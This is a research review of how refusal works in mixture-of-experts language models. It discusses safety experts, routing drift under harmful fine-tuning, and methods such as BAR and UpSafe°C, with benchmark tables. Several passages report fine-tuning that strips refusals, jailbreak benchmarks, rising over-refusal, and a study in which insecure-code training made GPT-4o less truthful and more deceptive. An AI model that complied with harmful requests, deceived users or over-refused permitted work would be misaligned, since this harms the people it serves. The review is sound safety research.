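Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, they initially found that most experts ran equally often on harmful and harmless prompts and a few showed large differences, as expected if the models have "safety experts". But this count included only the highest-scoring expert for each token. gpt-oss-20b runs four of the 32 experts in each layer, and the highest-scoring one has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Together, the four hold 15% of the router's probability, barely more than the 12.5% they would hold if the probability were spread evenly.

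When Marbut and colleagues counted all four experts, routing entropy, a measure of how evenly routing is spread, rose by 38%, and they concluded that the apparent concentration largely disappears. Some of that rise is automatic, because a router that always picked the same four experts would have zero entropy if only the first one counted and higher entropy if all four did. The nearly equal weights are better evidence for their conclusion, because they mean the top expert contributes little more to the layer's output than the other three.

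Marbut and colleagues also compared the influence of the "safety experts" on refusal with that of randomly chosen experts. The safety experts had more influence in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. Single experts often carried a substantial part of the refusal signal, but routing counts did not reliably identify them. Another part of the signal bypassed the experts, especially when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) included safety rules. They suggest that attention layers handle refusals that follow from such instructions, while the experts store refusals learned in training.

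These results don't refute *SAFEX*, which switched off experts it had linked to the response. Marbut and colleagues counted experts over the last five tokens of each prompt, and they suggest that this method may mostly find the experts that detect harm.

Calling any expert a safety expert may also be misleading. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that an expert usually specialises in narrow features from different subjects rather than in one domain. If so, an expert that matters for refusal would also handle many unrelated features, and switching it off could disrupt other behaviours along with refusal.

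In models with shared experts, which run on every token, part of the refusal mechanism seems not to depend on the router. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026), which proposes adding safety training to shared experts, examined four such models and found that safety-related neurons were 63–89% as dense in the shared experts as in the routed ones.

Overall, some experts matter much more to refusal than others, but no small group seems to produce it alone.

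### What the router responds to

If an MoE refused by sending harmful requests to special experts, a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic should go to clearly different experts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with three comparisons in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They measured the difference between the router's probabilities for two texts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, and counted how many of the eight most-used experts in each layer the texts shared.

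They first took the same harmful request with two answers, a refusal and a compliant one, and recorded the routing over each answer.

| Model | Shared experts out of 8: refusal and compliance, same request | Shared experts out of 8: refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Refusing and complying used almost the same experts, while refusals of two different requests shared fewer. The second comparison used harmless coding and translation tasks. Adding an instruction that made the model refuse them changed the routing very little (divergences of 0.01 and 0.03), whereas switching from coding to translation changed it a lot (0.34). Zhang and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. Routing diverged by 0.10 within these pairs, compared with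 about 0.23 for random pairs of harmful or harmless requests.

They conclude that routing mostly follows the topic, and that refusal often comes from what the chosen experts compute rather than from the choice of experts. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion from the same kinds of comparison.

The third result is less clear-cut than the first two. A divergence of 0.10 is more than 40% of the difference between random pairs, so intent may affect routing. But the rewrites also changed the subject somewhat. For example, a request for plans to turn a city into ruins became a request for plans to build a beautiful city. The published list has only seven such pairs.

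Totals could also hide a brief but important difference in which experts are used. Zhang and colleagues counted the most-used experts after adding up the routing weights over all the tokens they analysed. In dense models, much of refusal depends on the first few words of the answer. If an MoE used different experts for only those words, the totals for a long answer would barely change.

An experiment on a different behaviour shows why those first words might matter. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, chose which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B used without changing its weights. When they sent a colon in computer code to the experts that normally handle colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. Randomly chosen experts did not have this effect. Choosing the experts for only the first four tokens still raised the share to 60%, probably because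 each digit makes another digit more likely. Experts associated with a topic, such as money, made related words more likely but hardly changed the text.

Refusals also tend to continue once they have begun, so a small routing change at the start of an answer could have a large effect. Athmaram and colleagues did not test refusal, so this is only an analogy.

### How fine-tuning changes the routing

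Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, asked whether further training changes how an MoE routes harmful requests. They call the change safety routing drift and define it for a harmful request x as:

drift(x) = KL( softmax(r₀(x)) ‖ softmax(r(x)) ) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here r₀(x) is the list of router scores in the original safety-trained model, r(x) is the list after fine-tuning, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the resulting probabilities. Kim and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the request, just before the model starts to answer.

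Suppose a layer has four experts, two of them active, and their probabilities change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). The drift is 0.10, although the same two experts run. If the probabilities instead change from (0.40, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19) to (0.40, 0.20, 0.21, 0.19), the drift is only 0.0005, but the third expert replaces the second. Drift therefore measures how much the router's probabilities change, rather than how many active experts are replaced.

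Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite separately on two datasets. One contained about 5,500 harmless examples from Alpaca, and the other mixed 5,000 dialogue summaries from SAMSum with 500 harmful examples. Drift grew during training on both datasets. Its correlation with the harmfulness score was strong and statistically significant in all three models.

Training on the mixed data raised both drift and harmfulness much more than training on the harmless data did, though Kim and colleagues describe even the smaller rise in harmfulness as "nontrivial". One in 11 examples in the mixed data directly taught the model to answer harmful requests.

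They then added a penalty for drift to the training loss:

loss = task loss + average of KL( softmax(r₀(x)/τ) ‖ softmax(r(x)/τ) )

The average covers 100 harmful requests and every MoE layer. Setting τ below 1 concentrates the penalty on the experts with the highest scores. To save time, Kim and colleagues applied the penalty only once per pass through the training data, so it lengthened training by only about 2%. The penalty requires harmful requests but no example refusals.

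The table shows harmfulness scores in per cent for SAMSum and for a second task, writing database queries in SQL. Both training sets included the 500 harmful examples. For comparison, Kim and colleagues tried adding examples of safe answers to the training data instead of using the penalty.

| Model and task | Before | After mixed training | With safe examples | With drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
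| OLMoE, SAMSum | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SAMSum | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SAMSum | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |
| OLMoE, SQL | 0 | 64 | 41 | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SQL | 3 | 37 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SQL | 0 | 72 | 21 | 4 |

The penalty lowered the task scores by at most one point, though Kim and colleagues had chosen τ to keep the loss that small. It also limited harmfulness in five larger models that they trained on 500 purely harmful examples. These models' harmfulness scores ended between 2 and 8 with the penalty, compared with a rise to between 67 and 84 without it.

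These results are impressive, but they cover only resistance to harmful training data. They don't show how much refusal the penalty would preserve when a model is trained on harmless text, as in upcycling.

Kim and colleagues also did not report over-refusal, and a model that refuses everything would score zero on harmfulness. When Liang and colleagues used the method as a baseline, Qwen3-30B-A3B's over-refusal rate rose from 5% to 23%, and OLMoE's from 17% to 22%. Liang and colleagues were testing it in a different setting, as a jailbreak defense, so the rise may have come from their training data rather than from the penalty.

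### Does routing drift cause the harm?

The correlation alone doesn't show whether drift affects harmfulness. Kim and colleagues compared the two over the course of training, and two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

A router also has no separate view of the request. Its scores are a matrix W multiplied by the token's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar router scores, and conclude that the choice of experts reflects how the model represents its input. If fine-tuning changes W to W′ and h to h′, the change in the scores is:

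W′h′ − Wh = W(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h′

The first term comes from the changed hidden state, and the second from the changed router. In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, the second term was zero because they used LoRA on the attention layers only, leaving the router and the experts with their original weights. All the drift therefore came from changes in the hidden states. Those changes also went into the experts and on to later layers, where they could have weakened refusal even if every token had kept its original experts, in which case the drift would have accompanied the damage without causing it.

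The penalty's success is ambiguous in the same way. To keep the router's scores stable (64 in each of OLMoE's 16 layers), training has to keep the hidden states of harmful requests stable in the directions that determine those scores. Stabilising the hidden states might preserve the refusal signal directly, with stable routing as a by-product. The penalised models also gave the top-ranked experts even more weight than the original models had, so the penalty did not simply restore the old routing.

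Kim and colleagues see a run where they trained all of OLMoE's weights as stronger support for a causal role. Harmfulness rose from 0 to 58 without the penalty and only to 2 with it, even though the experts could still learn from the harmful examples. So a penalty on routing can be enough to keep a model refusing. But the penalty acted on all the weights, so it could have worked through the hidden states.

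The most direct evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who changed the routing without changing the weights. They had trained all of OLMoE's weights to resist three kinds of jailbreak, which raised the share of safe answers from 10–47% to at least 99%. When they made the trained model use the original model's routing while it processed each prompt, the share fell to 54–61%. A quarter to a half of the improvement survived, so the rest seems to have depended on the new routing.

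This test also has a weakness, because the experts had learned to work with the new routing and any unfamiliar routing might have disrupted them. A different repair method in the same paper lost only 4–6 points under the same test, but it had hardly changed the routing. A run with random routing changes of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

Given this test and the losses in *SAFEX*, routing probably has some causal effect on refusal. Whether routing drift explains the damage from harmless training is much less certain. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning an MoE on harmless text until it refuses less, then forcing its original routing on harmful requests. If the refusals came back, drift would be a cause, and otherwise the damage would be in the weights.

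### What this implies for upcycling

The studies above did not measure a dense model's refusals before and after upcycling, so we can only infer what their findings mean for an upcycled chat model.

Right after an exact conversion by plain copying, every expert has the same refusal behaviour. At this point, even very large routing drift would not change any answer, and no expert could be critical.

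Dependence on the router can develop only as the experts diverge. If the selected router weights add up to one, the output of a layer after some training is:

output(x) = FFN(x) + Δ̄(x) + Σ pᵢ(x) · δᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

FFN(x) is the original dense layer's output, Δ̄(x) is the average change across all the experts, and δᵢ(x) is the difference between expert i's change and that average. Only the last term depends on the router. If training weakens refusal through the average change, every expert loses it and routing can't restore it. If the experts change in different ways, some may keep refusal while others lose it, and the answer to a harmful request may depend on which experts the router picks.

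Plain upcycling may produce mostly the first kind of change. In the last layer of Ran and colleagues' plain upcycled model, the experts hardly specialised, and Wang and colleagues think upcycling is probably why Mixtral's experts specialise little. In such a model, refusal would probably stay spread out and weaken in all the experts together. Methods that make the experts different from the start, such as Drop-Upcycling and DivMoE, seem more likely to make refusal depend on routing.

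If routing follows topic, refusal could also weaken more for some subjects than for others. A question about nerve agents would tend to reach experts that had trained on a lot of chemistry, while a question about fraud might reach experts that had trained on business text. The model could keep refusing one and start answering the other. This can happen in a dense model too, but there every subject uses the same feed-forward weights. An average harmfulness score could hide such a gap, so a lab would need separate scores for each category of harm and a check that its safety prompts reach all the experts.

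Kim and colleagues' drift measure is hard to apply to upcycling because the dense model has no router to compare with. The converted model's first router usually has random weights, so its initial routing has nothing to do with safety. Penalising changes to that routing would preserve arbitrary assignments and discourage the specialisation that upcycling is meant to produce. The penalty makes more sense when a lab fine-tunes an MoE that has already had its safety training.

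The router cannot bypass any part of refusal that sits in the attention layers or shared experts. But unless the lab freezes those layers and experts, every token of the new text updates them, whereas only a few tokens update a rarely used expert.

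## Experiments that converted already post-trained models

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows one safety-trained model through plain upcycling. To do this, researchers would have to test the dense chat model, the MoE straight after conversion, and the same MoE after further training on ordinary text, using the same harmful and harmless requests each time.

Papers on conversion usually measure something other than safety. *SPRI* compared converted models with their dense parent, but measured translation quality. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) converts Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tests them on the standard benchmarks of earlier conversion papers. Hui and colleagues, who build experts from instruction-tuning checkpoints, report nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, but none of safety. *MoE-RBench* (2024) covers safety, but it compares different MoE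 and dense models after instruction tuning and doesn't test the same model before and after conversion.

Two teams have converted already post-trained models and then measured refusal. Both added new safety training along the way, so their high final scores don't show that the old refusals survived. The teams' intermediate models are more informative about that.

### How BAR adds experts to a finished model

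*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., April 2026) describes Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), a way to add skills to a finished chat model without retraining all of it. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two universities, started with a dense 7-billion-parameter model based on Olmo 2. It had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on chat and instructions, then reinforcement learning to follow precise instructions.

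For each new skill, Morrison and colleagues build an MoE with two experts per layer. The "anchor" expert is the chat model's feed-forward layer, which stays frozen. The other expert starts from the model's pretrained weights, before any post-training, because the team wanted a starting point without the constraints of post-training. In plain upcycling, by contrast, every expert starts with whatever the chat model has learned about refusing.

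The method has three stages:

1. Train a separate two-expert model for each skill. The math and code experts go through mid-training (up to 50 billion tokens of further pretraining on relevant text), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts get only the fine-tuning.
2. Put the anchor and the four new experts into one model with five experts per layer. Where the attention layers or other shared weights have diverged, take their average.
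3. Freeze everything except the router, and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all four skills, including safety.

During stage 1, the team gradually unfreezes the weights that the experts share. All of them stay frozen during mid-training. Fine-tuning unfreezes the embeddings and the output layer so that the model can learn new special tokens, and reinforcement learning unfreezes the rest, including attention.

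Earlier modular pretraining methods froze the shared weights, but this failed in post-training. With the embeddings and output layer frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use instead of 46.4. Math reinforcement learning made no progress when the shared layers were frozen. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly updates knowledge, which feed-forward layers store well, while post-training changes broader behaviour, including attention patterns. If they are right, keeping an untouched copy of the old feed-forward layer may not be enough to preserve a model's refusals.

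### Refusal without the safety expert

The team's safety score is the average of five tests, all scored so that higher is better. Four of them (HarmBench, TrustLLM, WildGuard and the DAN jailbreaks) mainly measure refusal of harmful requests. The fifth uses harmless prompts from WildJailbreak to measure over-refusal.

| Model | HarmBench | TrustLLM | WildGuard | DAN | Harmless prompts | Average |
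|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chat model | 52.8 | 21.8 | 68.4 | 13.3 | 100.0 | 51.3 |
| Math expert, math data only | 32.2 | 13.5 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 95.6 | 43.2 |
| Math expert, general data added | 66.6 | 55.0 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 98.4 | 72.7 |
| Code expert, code data only | 61.9 | 52.0 | 72.6 | 42.7 | 98.0 | 65.4 |
| Code expert, general data added | 63.4 | 69.2 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 99.6 | 77.3 |
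| Anchor, math, code and tool use | 62.8 | 63.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 | 98.8 | 74.9 |
| All five experts | 90.0 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

The initial model was not very safe, so there was little safety for conversion to remove. It answered every harmless prompt but did badly on most of the harmful ones, and its description includes no dedicated safety training.

The test of the math expert trained on math data alone is probably the closest published work to the missing experiment. The team converted a chat model, trained it on data chosen for another purpose, and compared refusal before and after. The HarmBench score fell by about 21 points and the WildGuard score by 15, even though every block kept the old feed-forward layer frozen. But the average for the code expert trained on code alone rose by 14 points, so the two results don't support a general rule about how further training affects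 refusal after conversion. Both results also reflect several causes, since half of the feed-forward weights came from a model with no post-training and the experts were fine-tuned on instructions as well as trained on text.

Ai2's *BAR* model page lists a checkpoint of the two-expert model from before any expert training, but gives no scores for it. Anyone could test that checkpoint against the dense chat model to separate the effect of the conversion from that of the training.

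### Why general data raised the safety score

Adding general chat and instruction data raised the math expert's score from 43.2 to 72.7, well above the initial model's. This is odd because Morrison and colleagues describe the added data as the same general data used to train the initial model.

The initial model's last training stage may explain the increase in refusals. That stage was reinforcement learning for precise instructions, which rewards a model for doing exactly what the user asks and could have weakened the refusals it learned in fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic weakened refusals in Lu and colleagues' small model. Another pass through the general data would then have restored some refusals. The expert's score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, fell from 77.8 to 70.6 over the same period, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

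It also requires the general data to contain refusals. The paper's appendix lists the datasets for each skill but not the general mixture, so nobody can count them from the published description. Its sources make refusals likely:

- *Tulu 3* (2024) took its chat data mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) also used prompts from WildChat, and replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1. All three models refuse some requests.
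- *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) includes experiments on a "no-refusal" version of the older Tulu 2 mixture, which implies that the ordinary version had refusals in it.

Tulu 3 also included dedicated safety datasets. When its developers removed them, the safety average changed while most other scores stayed about the same. If BAR's general mixture included some of that data, some of the "general" examples were safety training. Either way, a score of 72.7 does not mean the math expert kept the initial model's refusals.

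### When a weak model looks safe

The tool-use expert's results show that a single test can mislead. When trained only on tool-use data, the expert scored 89.1 on HarmBench, nearly as high as the finished five-expert model. Adding general data lowered its score to 66.6.

The model with the higher score was much worse at nearly everything else. Its chat score was 21.9, compared with 39.3 for the version with general data, and its score on the harmless prompts was 62.8, compared with 99.2. It may have refused too often, or it may have learned to produce little besides function calls and so failed to write harmful answers. The published scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

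Low ability does not always raise the safety score, however. The math-only expert was weak in most subjects and also became less safe. When Morrison and colleagues averaged the weights of separately mid-trained dense models, the merged model barely worked. It scored 11.9 on HarmBench and 2.4 on the harmless prompts, apparently because nonsense counts as a failure on both tests.

Neither explanation accounts for BAR's final result. The five-expert model is more capable than the initial one and does far better on all four tests of harmful requests. But it also refuses more harmless prompts, with its score on them down from 100 to 88. Nearly all of this drop came with the safety expert, since the model without it scored 98.8.

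### Does separate training prevent forgetting?

Morrison and colleagues argue that BAR protects safety because each skill has its own training pipeline. In an ordinary pipeline, they write, reinforcement learning on math and code comes after safety fine-tuning and makes the model forget it. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) repeats the argument, saying that behaviours become entangled, so changing one tends to break others.

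The comparison with other methods gives this little support:

| Method | Overall score | Four harmful-request tests | Harmless prompts | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, five experts | 49.1 | 95.5 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| BTX, five experts | 46.7 | 95.2 | 88.8 | 93.9 |
| Continual post-training | 45.3 | 94.1 | 89.2 | 93.1 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 92.8 |
| Retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | – | – | 90.4 |
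| Averaged dense models, no mid-training | 36.9 | 73.5 | 98.8 | 78.5 |

Continual post-training trains the dense chat model on the new data one skill at a time, which should cause forgetting. It scored less than a point below BAR. However, the paper doesn't give the order of the skills, and if safety came last, no later training could have made the model forget it.

BTX (Branch-Train-MiX) trains five separate dense models, then combines their feed-forward layers into an MoE and trains a router. It has no frozen anchor during training and nothing to stop the shared weights from diverging. Morrison and colleagues think this is why it did worse than BAR overall, particularly on code (32.1 against 49.9), although it was better at math and tool use. On safety it was 0.1 points behind. BAR's special features therefore seem to help with other skills much more than with refusal.

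Differences this small could easily be noise. The paper's appendix lists two sets of scores for what should be the same five-expert model, with 88.0 and 90.8 on harmless prompts and 96.0 and 93.8 on TrustLLM.

The model retrained without mid-training was 4 points worse than BAR on the harmful requests but nearly 11 points better on the harmless ones, so whether BAR is "safer" depends on how much weight the average gives to over-refusal. The model retrained with mid-training scored 3.6 points below BAR on the safety average. Without scores for the separate tests, it is unclear whether that model refused too little or too much.

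Comparing safety scores just before and just after reinforcement learning would directly test for forgetting. Morrison and colleagues reported these scores for the math and code experts but not for the retrained models. The safety score rose from 72.7 to 75.4 during math reinforcement learning and fell from 77.3 to 75.3 during code reinforcement learning. Both changes were small, but neither expert had received the dedicated safety data, so they had less safety training to lose.

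There is better evidence for the narrower claim that, once the safety expert is in place, a lab can replace a different expert without doing much harm to safety. When the team swapped an old code expert for a newer one, code performance rose by 16.5 points and the safety average fell from 94.3 to 94.0. After a similar upgrade of the math expert, the safety average rose from 92.9 to 94.0. The safety expert's weights did not change in these swaps, and the router's training data included safety examples each time.

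Keeping safety in a separate expert also worked much better than averaging it into a dense model. The two-expert safety model scored 94.6 by itself, while a dense model made by averaging the dense models for all the skills, without mid-training, scored 78.5.

The anchor was less successful at preserving the old chat model. The average chat score fell from 48.9 in the initial model to 38.7 in the finished one, and IFEval fell from 77.8 to 66.0. Knowledge stayed level, with MMLU at 59.3 before and 60.4 after. The initial model's reinforcement learning had taught precise instruction-following, but the frozen layer did not protect it. The other experts contribute to every answer, and the shared weights around the anchor had changed. A well-trained safe model converted with its feed-forward layers frozen could lose refusals in the same way.

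### Safety with fewer active experts

BAR's best results come from running all five experts on every token, so the router can reduce the safety expert's weight but can't leave it out. Ordinary MoEs run only some of their experts on each token, so Morrison and colleagues repeated the router training and the tests with fewer experts active.

| Active experts | BAR safety | BTX safety | BAR math |
|---|---|---|---|
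| 1 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 94.6 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 55.1 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 56.2 |

Safety held up far better than math. Even with only one active expert, the safety score stayed well above the 74.9 of the model without the safety expert, so the router must often have selected that expert for harmful requests. It seems not to have done so every time, since the HarmBench score fell from about 90 to 80.6. The score on harmless prompts was also lower, at 84.0.

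The router had learned to work with each number of experts, which probably limited the damage. *SafeStart* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which an operator runs a finished model with fewer experts to make it faster, such as Qwen1.5-MoE with two or three routed experts instead of four. Safety scores from testing an upcycled model with one number of active experts may not apply to another.

### UpSafe°C: new safety experts beside the old layer

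BAR started from a chat model with weak refusals. *UpSafe°C*, published in October 2025, started from models that already refused most plainly harmful requests, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. It also covered three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The method converts only the three layers where a linear classifier best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The team trained a separate classifier on each layer's internal state at the last token of a prompt. For the Llama model, the chosen layers were 13, 17 and 18. Converting layers 8, 9 and 10 instead lowered the safety rate on the WildJailbreak test from 90.8% to 76.0%.

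Each of the three layers keeps its original feed-forward network as a "general expert" and gets three copies of it as safety experts. Two of the four run on each token. The router's two selected weights always add up to one, so the conversion is function-preserving, although the team did not report a test of refusal at that point. It then trained the model in two stages:

1. Train the safety experts and the router on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, while freezing the general expert and preventing the router from choosing it.
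2. Freeze all the experts and train only the router, on the same 1,000 harmful requests and 915 harmless ones.

In the second stage, the team adds this loss to the ordinary next-token loss:

routing loss = −[ y · log p_safety + (1 − y) · log p_general ]

Here y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, p_general is the router's probability for the general expert (the original layer), and p_safety is its total probability for the three safety experts. The loss directly trains the router to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas routing in an ordinary MoE seems to follow topic more than intent. But because two experts run on every token and only one is general, at least one safety expert always runs, and the router can only make its weight small.

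### Results and the one-stage comparison

The team compared the finished model with the original, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and with a simpler MoE. The simpler MoE has the same converted layers and a frozen original expert, but the team trained its safety experts and router together in one stage. It serves as a baseline for the two-stage training and differs from plain upcycling, which trains on ordinary text.

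The table gives percentages. "Safety" averages four tests, one of which is WildJailbreak, and "general ability" averages tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Model | Version | Safety | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Original | 78.6 | 40.4 | 96.4 | 60.4 |
| | Fine-tuned | 87.6 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 58.7 |
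| | One-stage MoE | 87.9 | 61.6 | 82.8 | 59.8 |
| | UpSafe°C | 91.6 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 80.8 | 65.2 | 93.6 | 60.2 |
| | Fine-tuned | 84.3 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 53.1 |
| | One-stage MoE | 86.8 | 74.0 | 93.6 | 59.1 |
| | UpSafe°C | 92.6 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 60.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Original | 54.5 | 48.4 | 86.4 | 70.7 |
| | Fine-tuned | 86.3 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| | One-stage MoE | 84.6 | 61.2 | 69.2 | 74.9 |
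| | UpSafe°C | 89.8 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

UpSafe°C had the highest safety average for all six models. The one-stage MoE beat ordinary fine-tuning on safety for only three of them, so the gain seems to come from how the team trained the experts and router rather than from the MoE design alone. The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven, because the fine-tuned models used LoRA, with 20 to 34 million trainable parameters, while the MoEs had 1.6 to 1.9 billion.

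GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only answers rated 5 counted as unsafe. Some answers counted as safe may therefore have been quite harmful.

Over-refusal rose for every model except Llama. On difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the original model fully answered 71.6%, the UpSafe°C model 60.2% and the ordinarily fine-tuned model 59.1%. UpSafe°C produced fewer outright refusals than ordinary fine-tuning (30.1% versus 39.9%) but many more partial ones.

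An operator can adjust this balance without retraining. A "safety temperature" τ, between 0 and 1, shifts the router's scores before the softmax:

- the general expert's score changes by (0.5 − τ) · C
- each of the three safety experts' scores changes by (τ − 0.5) · C/3

The shifts are zero at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.8, the general expert loses 0.3C and each safety expert gains 0.1C, where C is a constant. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B increased safety on WildJailbreak from 70.4% to 86.4% and lowered the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered from 82.8% to 79.2%.

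As τ approaches 0, the method also sharpens the router's choice, so the general expert should get nearly all the weight. UpSafe°C trains only the routers and safety experts, so at that setting the model is practically the original one. It keeps its original refusals because training did not change the weights that produce them.

### Further training after UpSafe°C

In one experiment in the paper's appendix, the team fine-tuned the UpSafe°C version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples at a ratio of nine to one. They updated only the original dense model's parameters and kept the safety experts and routers frozen.

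| Version | WildJailbreak safety before | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 77.6% | 33.6% |
| UpSafe°C | 90.8% | 76.8% |
| UpSafe°C, with harmful training examples filtered out | 90.8% | 83.0% |

The team used a separate safety classifier for the filtering. Both UpSafe°C models learned the mathematics, with GSM8K scores rising from about 70% to over 90%.

UpSafe°C lost far less safety than the fine-tuned dense model, but it still lost 14 points even though its safety experts and routers did not change. The training could have altered the internal states that reach the router, or changed the original feed-forward layers in ways that made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Freezing the parts trained for safety therefore reduces the damage but does not eliminate it, at least when some of the new data is harmful.

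The run with filtering, which is closer to upcycling on ordinary text, lost about 8 points. But it was still a short fine-tuning run that left the safety experts unchanged. Plain upcycling trains every copy of the old feed-forward layer and seems to change them all a lot.

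## Honesty and other trained behaviours

An upcycled model could refuse every harmful request and still have become less honest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on two sets of programming examples, one with secure code and one with insecure code. The table gives scores in per cent, and higher is better.

| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
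|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Avoiding deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |

Testing only refusal would have suggested that the insecure code hardly changed the model. Schreiber and Goldstein saw a similar split when they trained 12 open models. In 15 runs, the model became less truthful or more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code, but only five of those runs showed both changes.

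Honesty is harder to judge than refusal, which a reader can usually recognise from the first few words. A false statement looks much like a true one, so judging honesty means finding out what the model knows, how sure it is, and whether it gives way when the user disagrees. These traits depend on different stages of training. For example, much of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, while post-training usually teaches it to admit ignorance. Upcycling could therefore damage some parts of honesty and improve others.

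### The comparison in MoE-RBench

*MoE-RBench* includes an early comparison of honesty in dense models and MoEs. It tested three versions of LlamaMoE against OpenLlama-3B, a dense model. LlamaMoE's developers had split the feed-forward layers of LLaMA-2-7B into experts and trained the result further. Before testing, the benchmark's team instruction-tuned all the models on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, after removing those related to safety.

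The MoEs and the dense model gave about equally harmful answers. The team also tested the models on Natural Questions, which measures factual recall, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA's MC2 score is the share of probability that a model assigns to the true answers on a list.

| Model | Active experts per layer | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA (MC2) |
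|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama-3B | dense | 16.1 | 35.6 |
| LlamaMoE-3B | 2 of 16 | 17.1 | 38.4 |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B | 2 of 8 | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B | 4 of 16 | 19.9 | 37.4 |

All three MoEs recalled more facts than the dense model, but one of them was less truthful. The MoEs also differed from each other on TruthfulQA by more than any of them differed from OpenLlama-3B, although all three came from the same parent.

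These results can't show whether honesty training survives conversion. LLaMA-2-7B is a base model, so it had no such training to lose, and OpenLlama-3B isn't LlamaMoE's parent. Showing whether it does would have required converting Llama-2-7B-Chat and comparing the converted model with the original.

### Calibration might improve

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

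calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / n) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|, summed over the groups b

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points.

Post-training adds refusals but tends to make calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) both cite earlier findings that base models are fairly well calibrated and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make them less so. If upcycling weakens the effects of post-training, a chat model could become better calibrated while it loses its refusals.

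*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. The next-token loss penalises misplaced confidence, so if a simple correction to a model's confidence would lower the loss, training should produce that correction. Reinforcement learning and preference training optimise other objectives, so the theory does not predict that models will be well calibrated after them.

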